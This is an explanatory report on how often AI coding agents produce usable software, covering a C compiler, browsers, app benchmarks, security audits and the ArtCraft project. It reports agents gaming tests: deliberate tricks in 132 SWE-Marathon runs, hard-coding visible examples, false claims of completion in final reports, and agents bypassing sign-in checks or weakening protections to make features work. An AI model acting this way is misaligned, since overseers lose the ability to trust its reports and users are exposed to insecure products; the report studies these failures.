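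The app works, but it has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent's picture for the App Store page had obvious formatting errors. Apple still approved the app without raising any objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could have dealt with a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps. The result justifies that warning, since even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each published app would cost $250 at $25 per attempt, plus the cost of waiting for replies.

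### What a single success proves

A single success proves that agents can do the job under the conditions of that run. For the compiler, these included two weeks, $20,000, excellent tests, GCC to compare against, and an experienced researcher who repaired the harness when the agents got stuck. Nobody knows whether a second $20,000 run would produce another compiler that can build Linux. The App Store experiment likewise showed only that an agent can get a simple app published with very little help.

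Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler and the browser because the projects' makers hadn't said clearly what they were measuring. Both projects were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software for other people to use. Lin told Willison that Cursor had never intended the browser to be usable. Outside users tested both as software anyway, and their findings are the best evidence of how good the products were.

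The compiler was released with a small bug that stopped some users from compiling even "hello world", the traditional first exercise for programmers. A user reported the failure within hours. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison of the two compilers, explains that on new installations of two common Linux systems, CCC looked for two standard files in the wrong place.

When the same comparison tested the compiler on the Linux kernel, all 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but linking, which joins the compiled files into one program, failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, so the set-ups may have differed and the two results don't necessarily conflict.

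The most dramatic result came from the database program SQLite. The version built with Claude's compiler gave correct answers, but took two hours and six minutes to finish a test that took the GCC version 10.3 seconds. A single query took 7,432 seconds of that time. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to slow code repeated in a loop of about a billion steps. But the GCC version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps, so it must have used a shortcut that the other version missed. The more likely cause is a compiler bug that didn't affect the answers. Without that query, the slowdown is roughly tenfold.

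Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satire that reports real measurements. On eight standard test programs, the compiler's output had over 70% lower performance on average than GCC's. One of the eight crashed every time on an Arm processor. The compiler also accepted faulty C code that GCC rejects.

Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for finding compiler bugs, looked at correctness. These tools generate random C programs and check whether the compiled versions behave correctly. An earlier user had found that Claude's compiler silently miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. These error rates are much higher than the 99% pass rate on the standard tests would suggest, probably because the agents had worked on those tests for two weeks and had never seen the random programs.

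Regehr then asked OpenAI's Codex to fix each bug as it turned up. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each tool revealed no more errors. Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, had reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation" but thought the agents had designed parts of it to pass the tests, and expected it to do badly on other programs. Regehr had considered the same possibility, but found that a few small repairs were enough, at least for the parts of C that the tools cover. The basic design was therefore sounder than the bugs suggested. Regehr still concluded that for people who work on professional compilers, the compiler "isn't even a useful prototype".

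Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile Cursor's browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Lin told Willison that the agents were allowed to introduce small errors because requiring every change to be perfect would have slowed the work. Other agents usually fixed the errors within a few changes. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment with thousands of changes an hour, but someone still has to pick a working version before release, which nobody did at first.

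Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. He was "very surprised to see something this capable emerge so quickly". Both reports are credible, and they differ mainly because Cursor repaired the release in between. Cursor's staff made modest claims for the browser. The chief executive said it "kind of works", and Jonas Nelle, an engineer there, told Goldman that it wasn't yet a reason to delete Chrome.

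embedding-shapes then built a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days, as Willison reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). It has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and uses no outside Rust libraries. It also displays real web pages, although it may support fewer features. Rašić's browser, the work of a newer Claude model, is the only one of the three known to have a daily user.

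## How often do agents deliver a working product when many builds are scored?

Single builds like Carlini's compiler can't show how often agents succeed, so researchers also have agents build sets of applications and score every product by the same rules. In the newest results, from December 2026, the best model's web apps passed 84% of their tests on average. The share of apps that pass every test can be much lower than the average score. In March, the top five models' apps passed 56% of the tests on the same suite on average, but only 9% of the apps passed every test.

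### Who made the tests, and what they ask for

Most of these suites come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long software projects, including copies of five well-known products such as Slack and Excel. Its lead authors work at Abundant, a start-up that builds training tasks for AI companies. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) added 12 business applications on behalf of Mercor, which sells training data made by human experts. *App-Bench* comes from AfterQuery, which also sells training data.

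The largest suite, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), belongs to the evaluation company Vals AI. According to Sacra's *Vals AI embeds evals into developer workflow*, the company also builds tests from its customers' own code. *SaaSBench* comes from a Chinese university and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although Qwen finished last in both of the benchmark's harnesses. *ProjDevBench* is the only purely academic suite.

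| Suite | What agents build | What they receive | Limit or typical use | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Marathon* | 20 projects, 5 of them copies of products | Required outcomes, usually with some visible tests | 2 to 10 hours | Projects that pass everything |
| *SWE-Marathon-Ext* | 12 business applications | A detailed specification | A time limit | Average share of checks passed |
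| *SaaSBench* | 30 business systems | A specification averaging 4,363 lines, plus notes on ambiguous points | About 30 minutes and 12 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness | Average score, with partial credit |
| *ProjDevBench* | 20 student programming projects | The assignment, sometimes with partial code | 2 to 18 submissions | Tests (80%) and code review (20%) |
| *App-Bench* | 6 web apps | One prompt | Three attempts, of which the best counts | Share of 151 rubric items |
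| *Vibe Code Bench* | 100 web apps, 50 of them for the published scores | Less than a page of plain language | 5 hours or 1,000 turns | Average share of tests passed |

A company that sells training data benefits if current models seem to need more of it, so it has a reason to choose hard tasks, and it could set impossible ones by accident. The best protection is a reference product that passes every test, which both SWE-Marathon suites and *SaaSBench* require. For Vibe Code Bench, Vals AI's standard was that independent developers should be able to build an app that passes 100% of the tests. The benchmark didn't fully meet that standard at first. In November 2026, Vals AI fixed or removed some test steps that were impossible or ambiguous, so some earlier failures were caused by the tests rather than the agents.

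### One product from instructions to score

One of the twelve business applications is a copy of Calendly, a service that lets people book appointments in someone else's free hours. The agent starts in an empty folder with a single document. The document names the product to copy, sets technical details such as the port and the start script, and describes in detail the requests that other software can send to the product. The agent chooses the architecture and can't see the tests or the reference version.

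When the agent has finished, a program sends requests directly to the product and checks the replies. Each task in this suite has between 39 and 187 checks, each of which passes or fails. In this task, some checks cover routine functions such as logging in, and others cover scheduling, the hard part, where the product must handle time zones and clock changes correctly and never let two people book the same slot.

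A second agent then opens the product in a browser, clicks and types as a user would, and marks each of a list of weighted criteria as passed or failed. The two kinds of grading count equally, so a product that passed 80% of the program's checks and 60% of the browser criteria would score 70%.

There is no pass mark, so the score doesn't determine whether a product with 70% is finished. That product would fail under SWE-Marathon's rule, which takes the lower of the two grades and counts only projects that pass everything. Vibe Code Bench's rule falls between these two. Each test is a short sequence of user actions, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. A test now counts as passed only if every step works, and an app's score is the share of its tests that pass.

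Chauhan and colleagues had eight models build the Calendly copy three times each. On average, the 24 products passed 84% of the checks in the group they handled best, but only 33% of the scheduling checks. Sixteen products let two people book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward.

Whether such a product is usable depends on the customer. The double bookings seem to happen only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, so a tutor with five pupils might never see one. A busy clinic probably would, and for a clinic the product fails at its main purpose even if it passes most of the checks.

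A product can also get a moderate average score even if hardly anyone could use it. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, which companies use to track customers and sales, passed about 85% of the program's checks but only about 14% of the browser criteria. Much of the software existed, but users couldn't reach it through the interface. Weighting the two results equally gives a score of about 50%.

### Why many checks can pass when few products do

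Suppose an app has 20 features, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 will work in only 36% of builds (0.95²⁰). If each feature works 99% of the time, that share rises to 82%.

The gap widens as the number of checks grows. SWE-Marathon's copy of Slack has to pass 143 checks before anyone looks at its user interface: 129 of its API, 11 of a gateway to the older chat system IRC, and three of its recovery from crashes. An agent that passed each check 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 143 in only about 24% of attempts. A low rate of complete success therefore doesn't rule out products that are nearly right.

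Test failures within an app aren't independent. A broken login page can make an app fail every test that needs an account, while an app without such a fault may pass nearly everything. Results that Tran and colleagues published in March show this effect. Their five best models passed an average of 56% of tests, with about nine or ten tests per app. If the tests were independent, only about 0.4% of the apps would have passed all of them. In fact, 22 of the 250 apps (8.8%) did, and another 32 scored zero.

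So the simple calculation underestimated the share of complete apps by a factor of about 20, but that share was still far below the share of tests passed. Even those 22 apps may have had small faults, because at the time a test counted as passed if 90% of its steps worked.

For the twelve business applications, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74% of the checks on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 73%. These averages don't show how many products worked. For each product, Chauhan and colleagues report the average score on the group of tests that the models handled worst. A complete product must pass every test in that group, so the share of complete products can't be higher than that average. The averages range from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 25%, so at most a quarter of the 288 builds can have passed everything. The true share is probably much lower, since a build that did well on the hardest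 group could still fail other tests.

None of the copies of Figma, HubSpot, Zapier and Notion was complete. The models passed an average of 0% to 2% of the checks in the worst group, and one perfect product among 24 would have raised that average to at least 4%.

Chauhan and colleagues interpret the worst group as each product's hardest function, but that isn't always right. For Zapier, HubSpot and Notion, the worst group's scores exactly match the interface test scores, so poor interfaces may explain them instead. Choosing the best and worst groups after seeing the results also exaggerates the difference between them, though neither problem affects the upper limit.

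Desai and colleagues measured complete success directly by testing 13 combinations of model and harness, each with five attempts at every project, for 1,300 runs in total. Experts estimated that the projects would take a person 40 to 400 hours. No combination completed more than 30% of its attempts. According to a summary of a conference talk on the suite by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best result, at 26%, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

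Opus's 26% success rate covers long software projects in general. Five of the 20 tasks were to copy a product, and the other 15 included porting a program to another language and training a small model. Each combination made 100 attempts, 25 of them at the five products. Opus's 26 successes could include all 25 product attempts or none of them, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often it can build a working application.

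In 132 of the 1,300 runs, the agent submitted work containing a deliberate trick to get past the tests. The suite's defences caught every trick the researchers identified. Without those defences, up to 10% of all runs could have counted as successes through cheating, which is a lot when the best agent succeeds 26% of the time.

In *ProjDevBench*, the automatic judge accepted 27.38% of submissions, which isn't the share of projects that agents finished. Agents could submit several times, so one that failed twice and then succeeded would have an acceptance rate of 33% on a project it had completed. The 27.38% also covers all the agents together, while the highest score, 77.85 out of 100, is for the best combination, GPT-5 in Codex. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't establish the same gap between partial and complete success.

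AfterQuery had two developers grade the products by hand. The best of ten tools implemented about 77% of the required features, and no tool completed all six apps. These results count only the best of three attempts at each app, so a customer who pays for one attempt should expect less.

The highest rates of complete success come from *ViBench* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced fully correct software on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42% of the time. Models of the same generation produced very few perfect apps in March. The difference may be partly because some *ViBench* tasks involved adding a feature to an existing, stable product, which was easier than starting from nothing. The results also depend on the number and difficulty of the tests, since "fully correct" means only that the software passed them.

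### The newest scores

Of these suites, only Vibe Code Bench appears to have scores for the models of late 2026. The figures below come from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on 3 December. All the models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so they might score differently in their makers' own products.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Model cost per app | Time per app |
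|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | $7.92 | 44 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |

In March, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score, 61.8%, at a cost of $11.91 per app. Muse Ember now scores slightly higher and costs five cents per app.

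Agents have probably improved more since March than these numbers show, because Vals AI made the grading stricter on 23 November. A test used to pass if 90% of its steps worked, and now every step must work. A second model also now reviews each failure and discards any that the recorded evidence doesn't support, which helps the agents. But Vals AI reports that all scores fell when it applied the new rules to apps the models had already built.

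The slowest of the ten best models averaged 96 minutes per app, so the five-hour limit can rarely have mattered. Most runs must have ended because the agent treated the app as finished. This was often a mistake, since Vals AI concludes that no model consistently delivers apps that pass every test.

Fable 5.2's average score of 83.5% does not mean a five-in-six chance of getting a finished app, because the average doesn't show how many apps passed every test. That share could be anywhere from zero, if every app failed a test or two, to 83%, if the rest failed completely. If the nine or ten tests per app were independent, about 18% of the apps would pass them all. The true share is probably higher, because failures cluster in certain apps, as they did in March.

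### Success rates by size and kind of product

The December scores don't separate simple apps from complicated ones, but Tran and colleagues separated them in March. Averaged over all 16 models, apps for personal use, such as a habit tracker, passed 43% of their tests. Apps that someone might build to start a business passed 30%, and internal tools for companies, which often have several kinds of user with different permissions, passed 19%.

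The pattern was weaker among the best models. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 77% on personal apps to 49% on company tools, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57% on personal apps, 63% on business ideas and 51% on company tools. The test set had only 12 personal apps, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Connections to outside services made a bigger difference. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of tests on apps that needed neither payments nor email, but 30% on apps that needed both. Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 64% to 42%. Only seven apps needed both services, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the average over all 16 models also fell by more than half.

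Large business systems had by far the lowest scores. In *SaaSBench*, where a specification can run to thousands of lines, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.68%. The measure is called "Pass@1", which usually means complete success, but here it includes partial credit. Some agents averaged above zero but below 1% on a whole group of products. If only complete products counted, one success among 30 products would already give an average of 3.3%.

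The scores are low partly because the checks in *SaaSBench* depend on one another. If the product doesn't start or nobody can log in, the grader skips the later checks and gives no points for them. In a sample of 480 parts of systems built by two agents, 63.5% belonged to software that never ran stably. Agents may therefore have written more correct code than the scores reflect, but a company couldn't have used it without repairs.

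*SaaSBench* also divides its products into six fields, but those results are too unstable to rank the fields. On data and content systems, Opus 4.7 scored 8% in one harness and 37% in another. On customer and growth software, it scored 36% in the first harness and 22% in the second.

The table below gives the rates that the suites' results support. It leaves out *ProjDevBench* and *App-Bench* because their published scores don't give a rate for a single attempt at a whole application with current models.

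| Kind of product | Models tested | Average share of checks passed | Products that passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small web app, described in under a page | Best model, December 2026 | 84% | Probably more than 18% |
| The same apps, older and more lenient grading | Top five models, March 2026 | 56% | 9% |
| Copy of a well-known business application | Eight models, August 2026 | 27% to 74%, depending on the model | At most 25% across all models |
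| Long software project, a quarter of them copies of products | Best agent, June 2026 | Not part of the score | 26% |
| Large business system with a specification of thousands of lines | Best agent, May 2026 | 21%, with partial credit | At most 21% |

All the rows except the first show results for older models. Nobody appears to have published new results on those products for the models of late 2026, which would probably do better. On small web apps, the share of tests the best model failed fell from 38% to 16% in nine months. Agents may have improved just as much at building large business systems, or they may still be failing to get them to run.

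## Why do products that look finished fail in use?

Juan Manuel Servera Bondroit, a solution architect at Microsoft, gave a team of coding agents more than 180 issues, or separate pieces of work, for one application. After five days the agents had completed 47, and their checks were passing. But when Servera Bondroit tried the application, signing in was impossible.

*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes this case and an experiment it prompted. The application was a training exercise with invented data, in which housing staff coordinate energy-saving work on residents' homes. The preparation was unusually thorough. Servera Bondroit spent several weeks working out the requirements with research agents, then about a week building a simple working first version, including sign-in. One agent turned the results into the list of issues, and a coordinating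 agent assigned them to others working in parallel.

During the build, the agents moved the code to a new layout, and a new version replaced the one that worked. The new version passed checks that it was running, could restart and rejected anyone who hadn't signed in. That last check would pass even if the application rejected everyone, and none of the checks tested whether the right people could get in. An employee needed both an account with the right role and a matching entry in the application's own staff records, and the new version lacked those entries.

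An earlier log had already recorded that a user could pass the account checks and still get the error "no staff record with this oid", but it's unclear whether the later agents read it. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin list five possible explanations for the failure, including an excess of requirements, forgotten lessons and too little use of the product by a person. They concede that one example isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. They suggest having a staff member sign in and open a case before the agents start each new batch of work. They didn't test this rule, but it would have exposed the fault the first time anyone followed it.

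### Ten features and an unannounced change

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin suspected that agents that keep adding features gradually break what they built earlier. They had three models (GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) build the same small Python package for managing housing cases. Each run added ten features in a fixed order, and 127 hidden tests checked the result. The agent then received an unannounced request to divide the cases into regions and require a manager's approval to transfer a case between them.

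They compared five working arrangements. In the simplest, the agent only built features, and in another it had more time to build each one. In the other three, every feature was followed by an extra session in which the agent either tidied the code and added tests, reviewed the code without changing it, or fixed anything that violated the written requirements. Each model did 21 runs in each arrangement, for a total of 315 runs across all models, at about $2 per run. The averages and totals in the table are calculated from the results for each model.

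| Arrangement | Average share of hidden tests passed | Runs that passed all 127 tests (of 63) | Gemini runs that handled the change (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 96.7% | 23 | 6 |
| Features only, with more time | 97.0% | 24 | 7 |
| Tidying after each feature | 98.2% | 33 | 8 |
| Review after each feature | 97.5% | 36 | 16 |
| Repair after each feature | 98.2% | 38 | 11 |

Only one of the 315 runs finished the ten features with something broken that had worked before. This is probably largely because the harness discarded any change that failed and stopped agents from editing tests they had already accepted. Agents without those protections may do worse. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who gave agents successive maintenance tasks in real Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents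 rather than people had written the previous changes. The gap grew to 14 points when the earlier tests also had to keep passing.

Missing features were a bigger problem. The runs passed 97.5% of the hidden tests on average, but only 154 of the 315 (49%) passed them all. GPT 6.1 Sol completed all ten features in only 43 of its 105 runs, mostly because it failed to complete the ninth, which ranked cases by priority. Its agents had earlier written a test requiring a restricted view of the data to reject every operation outside a fixed list. Ranking was a new operation, so adding it made the test fail, and the agents weren't allowed to change it. Some sessions ended with the agent asking for permission when nobody was available to respond.

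Gemini had the opposite problem. Contractors were supposed to read the data but never change it, and Gemini's code enforced this by blocking the write operations that existed at the time. The change request added new write operations, and the contractors' view allowed them. Gemini handled the change correctly in 48 of 105 runs, compared with 103 for Sonnet. A list of allowed operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones because, if nobody updates it as the product grows, a new feature is blocked and somebody notices, whereas an outdated list of forbidden operations gives people access they shouldn't have.

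Even the researchers missed this in their follow-up. They replayed complete tasks on the finished packages and found nothing that had stopped working. But the only operation they tried through the contractors' view was an old write operation, which the code still blocked.

Tidying the code made it simpler but roughly doubled the cost of building and didn't consistently make the later change cheaper. Review looks more promising for Gemini, with 16 successes against 8 for tidying, but that difference could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. The experiment also can't directly explain the sign-in failure, because the package had no staff accounts to set up and nobody had to put it online.

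### Good results on the examples, poor results afterwards

*AgentSWE*, from October 2026, measures the difference between how well a product seems to work during development and how well it works afterwards. The products are agents, each built for one recurring job such as translating scientific papers. In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder, and in another ten it adds a capability to an existing agent. In these 20 tasks, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases to practise on. The finished product is then tested on six hidden cases, which also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. In the other five tasks, the builder tries to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark.

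Five models built products in the Codex harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average score for new agents, at 19.1 out of 100, and 20 of the 50 new agents scored zero. For added capabilities, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 shared the highest average, 31.6. In the improvement tasks, no model closed more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score on average.

These scores are low partly because the tasks are hard. *AgentSWE* based the new agents on mature open-source programs and then added requirements. The builders also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The scores therefore don't show how often a typical customer would be disappointed. The causes of failure are more informative, and the paper identifies three.

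Many builders fitted their products to the visible examples. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on their examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them was hard-coded for its two examples. In an improvement task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted incoming jobs by keyword and attached ready-made instructions for the categories it had seen. This raised its score by 59.4 points on the visible cases but lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

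Other products had hollow code, which looks complete but does little or nothing when it runs. The new agents failed to produce a valid result in 157 of 270 hidden trials, nearly always because they stopped with an error or ran out of time. Reading the code didn't reveal which ones would fail. With the weakest builder excluded, a language model grading the source code gave an average of 44.2 points to the agents that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others. Hollow code can also fail silently. One addition to a documentation tool passed every check on the form of its output and reported that its work was complete, but it left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case.

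Unsupported claims of completion were less common in the builders' final reports, but they matter because a customer may have only the report to rely on. In 9 of 61 reports, the builder claimed to have finished something that its own records showed it hadn't. The researchers found no such contradiction in any report that admitted partial failure. An agent is therefore probably more reliable when it admits a problem than when it claims success.

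Simple remedies helped only a little. On the paper-translation task, having two examples instead of none raised the average score from 0 to 34.3, but four examples did no better than two. Telling the builder to write extra cases and run its product from start to finish raised the score from 39.2 to 48.9 on that task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another. With three builds per condition, both of these gains could be due to chance.

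### Why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes

One defence against hollow code is to make agents test their work thoroughly. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes an especially careful attempt at this. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals, without looking at the original code. For each utility, one agent turned the manual into a checklist and a set of tests, another wrote the program, and others with no memory of the earlier work audited it. A person settled questions that the manual left open.

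The rewritten "make", a tool that runs the steps needed to turn source code into finished programs, passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits. Yet it could initially build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of real software, and the repairs took about another week. The rewritten "less", which displays long text files, accepted eleven options that had no effect. These went unnoticed through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

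An agent that writes both the program and its tests bases them on the same understanding of the task, so the tests can pass even when that understanding is wrong. If it thinks that supporting an option just means accepting it, it will write code that accepts the option and a test that checks only for acceptance, and the test will pass. If it overlooks a requirement, it will write neither the feature nor a test that would fail without it.

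Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of a product's 200 requirements. If it writes tests based on the same understanding, they will miss all ten mistakes. If a separate tester independently misunderstands 5% of the requirements, the chance that both misunderstand a given requirement is only 0.25% (0.05²). That leaves an average of 0.5 mistakes undetected, or fewer if the two misunderstand the same requirement in different ways.

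Real testers are rarely that independent. The auditors of "make" started fresh, but they worked from the same manual as the builder, and copies of one model are likely to misread a confusing passage in the same way. Building the Linux kernel is a much better test because its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the manual. Tests by outsiders can have gaps too. The agents' tests, four audits and the original project's test suite all failed to detect a missing option in the search tool "grep".

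Shafique and colleagues also fed random input to the agents' finished programs and found them typically as reliable as the human-written originals, and often more so. The agents' programs had fewer memory errors but were more likely to get stuck in endless loops. Random input mainly reveals crashes and hangs, and an option that does nothing is unlikely to cause either, so these results are consistent with the "make" example.

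### Security flaws

Functional tests are even less useful for security, because they usually check that a product does what its users want, while attackers do things ordinary users never try. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble a message from fragments sent over a network. All three passed every public test, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs did not follow a rule in the instructions about overlapping fragments, which attackers can exploit. Test feedback can even make a program less secure. Attacks on a web program written by another model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with and 42% when it did.

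The best measurement of applications in use is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. From the 984 that were web applications anyone could visit, they picked 200 at random. They ran four automated audits on each one, tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and counted a flaw only if two of them agreed that an attacker could exploit it. That reduced 11,150 initial reports to 1,186 flaws.

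Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of all the flaws high or critical. In 64% of the applications, people could see or do things they weren't entitled to. In 54%, an attacker could insert commands or code through the program's input, and 51.5% had faulty sign-in or session checks.

Some of these flaws came from the same habits that make a product look finished. In one application, the agent left a note to add password checking later and, "for now", let anyone sign in with a known email address. Another agent got around a sign-in error by adding a second way to sign in, with a fixed username and password. Deng and colleagues attribute 174 flaws to designs meant for a quick demonstration and 100 to fixes that restored a function by weakening a protection. But they attribute most of the flaws, 63%, to gaps in what the agent or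 its user knew about security.

The study behind the 91% figure included no comparable audit of human-written applications, so it can't show whether agents do worse than people. Four audits would probably find some problem in most software. The applications also came from ordinary users who could give instructions throughout, and the study appeared in June 2026, before the newest models. It is strong evidence that people put agent-built applications online with serious flaws, but weaker evidence of what a current agent would produce alone.

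Newer models still have the problem in some form. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a new application in a project that already contained others (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*). Compared with results in an empty project, the share that were correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing applications were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure. The effect was much larger when agents had to fill in missing parts of existing C and C++ projects, a test that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In that test, the average difference between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4 points.

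In a long autonomous build, the agent writes most of the surrounding code itself, so one early flaw could spread through the whole product. But when Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review seems well worth its cost, although it would still miss about 30% of the flaws.

An agent's repairs also need review because they can introduce new flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 security failures in agent-written code that had passed its checks. In 52 of them (31%), the agent had created the flaw while repairing something else. Some of these flaws were in configuration files or build scripts, which a reviewer of the main program might not open.

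### ArtCraft's 30,928 tests

The largest recent example of a product that looked finished is ArtCraft, a set of free applications that imitate Adobe's creative software and Microsoft Office. A developer began building it with Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of September 2026. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), after 12 days of public history it had 2.6 million lines of code and 30,928 automated tests, about one per 85 lines.

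The developer had projected on Reddit that the applications would match Adobe's almost completely within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer then told Hacker News readers that the applications were "not anywhere close to ready". According to the project's own plan, it was 45% ready for real work and needed an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agent time to reach full equivalence.

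Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tried the applications and reached a similar but more favorable verdict. The photo editor could do real work, and the drawing program was good enough for ordinary jobs. But some tasks seemed to work until the reviewers went beyond a simple demonstration, and they didn't recommend the suite to most professionals. By the definition used here, some of the applications were probably usable for a hobbyist but not for a professional designer.

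Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, researchers at two German universities, then measured how much repair the project needed. They studied the first 13 applications up to 13 November. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports that between 30% and 40% of all saved and proposed changes were bug fixes, up to twice the share in the early days of 70 popular projects that predate coding agents. Sobania and Briesch take this as a sign that agent-generated code needs more fixing.

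That may be true, but ArtCraft also had far more people looking for bugs. Within 12 days, 2,075 outsiders had reported problems or made requests. Within six weeks, the seven applications that launched first had about 300 contributors each, which took the older projects about three years. A project with that many testers would find its bugs sooner even if its code were no worse. The method may also inflate the share, since it counts every change inside a proposed bug fix as a fix. Sobania and Briesch didn't separate repairs by agents from repairs by people, so we can't tell from their figures whether the agents could have fixed the applications without outside help.

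## How does the openness of the brief change the result?

The agents that built ArtCraft had Adobe's and Microsoft's programs to imitate, so nobody had to decide what a photo editor or a spreadsheet should do. Agents' longest successful projects have had briefs like this, where someone has already defined the correct behaviour and the agents can check their work against it. Agents do worse when they have to find out what a client wants, and their results are hard to judge when they choose the product themselves.

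Briefs range from closed to open. For software that books appointments, an agent might get any of these:

- a working booking program, with instructions to write another that behaves identically
- a specification that lists every feature and rule
- a short request from a clinic, whose staff can answer questions about cancellations and holidays
- an invitation to build something that clinics would pay for

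The openness of a brief and the difficulty of the product can vary separately. A one-sentence request for a small game leaves nearly everything to the agent, but the newest models can build one easily. The business systems in SaaSBench come with specifications of thousands of lines, and the best agent scored 21% on them. Comparing scores on different products therefore can't show the effect of openness, which has to be tested by having agents build the same product from more and less detailed briefs.

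### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The clearest test with a closed brief is *MirrorCode*. It was developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Agents must rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools and software for biologists. All run from typed commands and have no graphical interface.

The agent works in a container without internet access. It can run the original program with any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code. If the program sorts tables, for example, the agent can give it an empty table or one with missing values and note exactly what the program prints. The agent also gets the documentation and some example tests, which it can run any number of times. It then has to design and write its own version.

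After the agent submits its code, Epoch AI copies it to another container without the original program, so the new version can't call the old one. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version's output, including error messages, must match the original's exactly. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass them by storing the right answers. An attempt counts as a success only if every test passes.

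Epoch AI's leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Each model writes each program in two languages, usually Go, which is popular, and Ada, which isn't widely used. It gets three attempts at each version, for a total of 90. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. The token limit is generous, since Carlini's agents used about 2.14 billion tokens for the whole C compiler.

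Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, and that even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

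Clark (2026) quotes a higher result from the benchmark's paper. At least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests for four more. Unlike the 56%, which is one model's success rate, these figures count only the best run by any model on each program.

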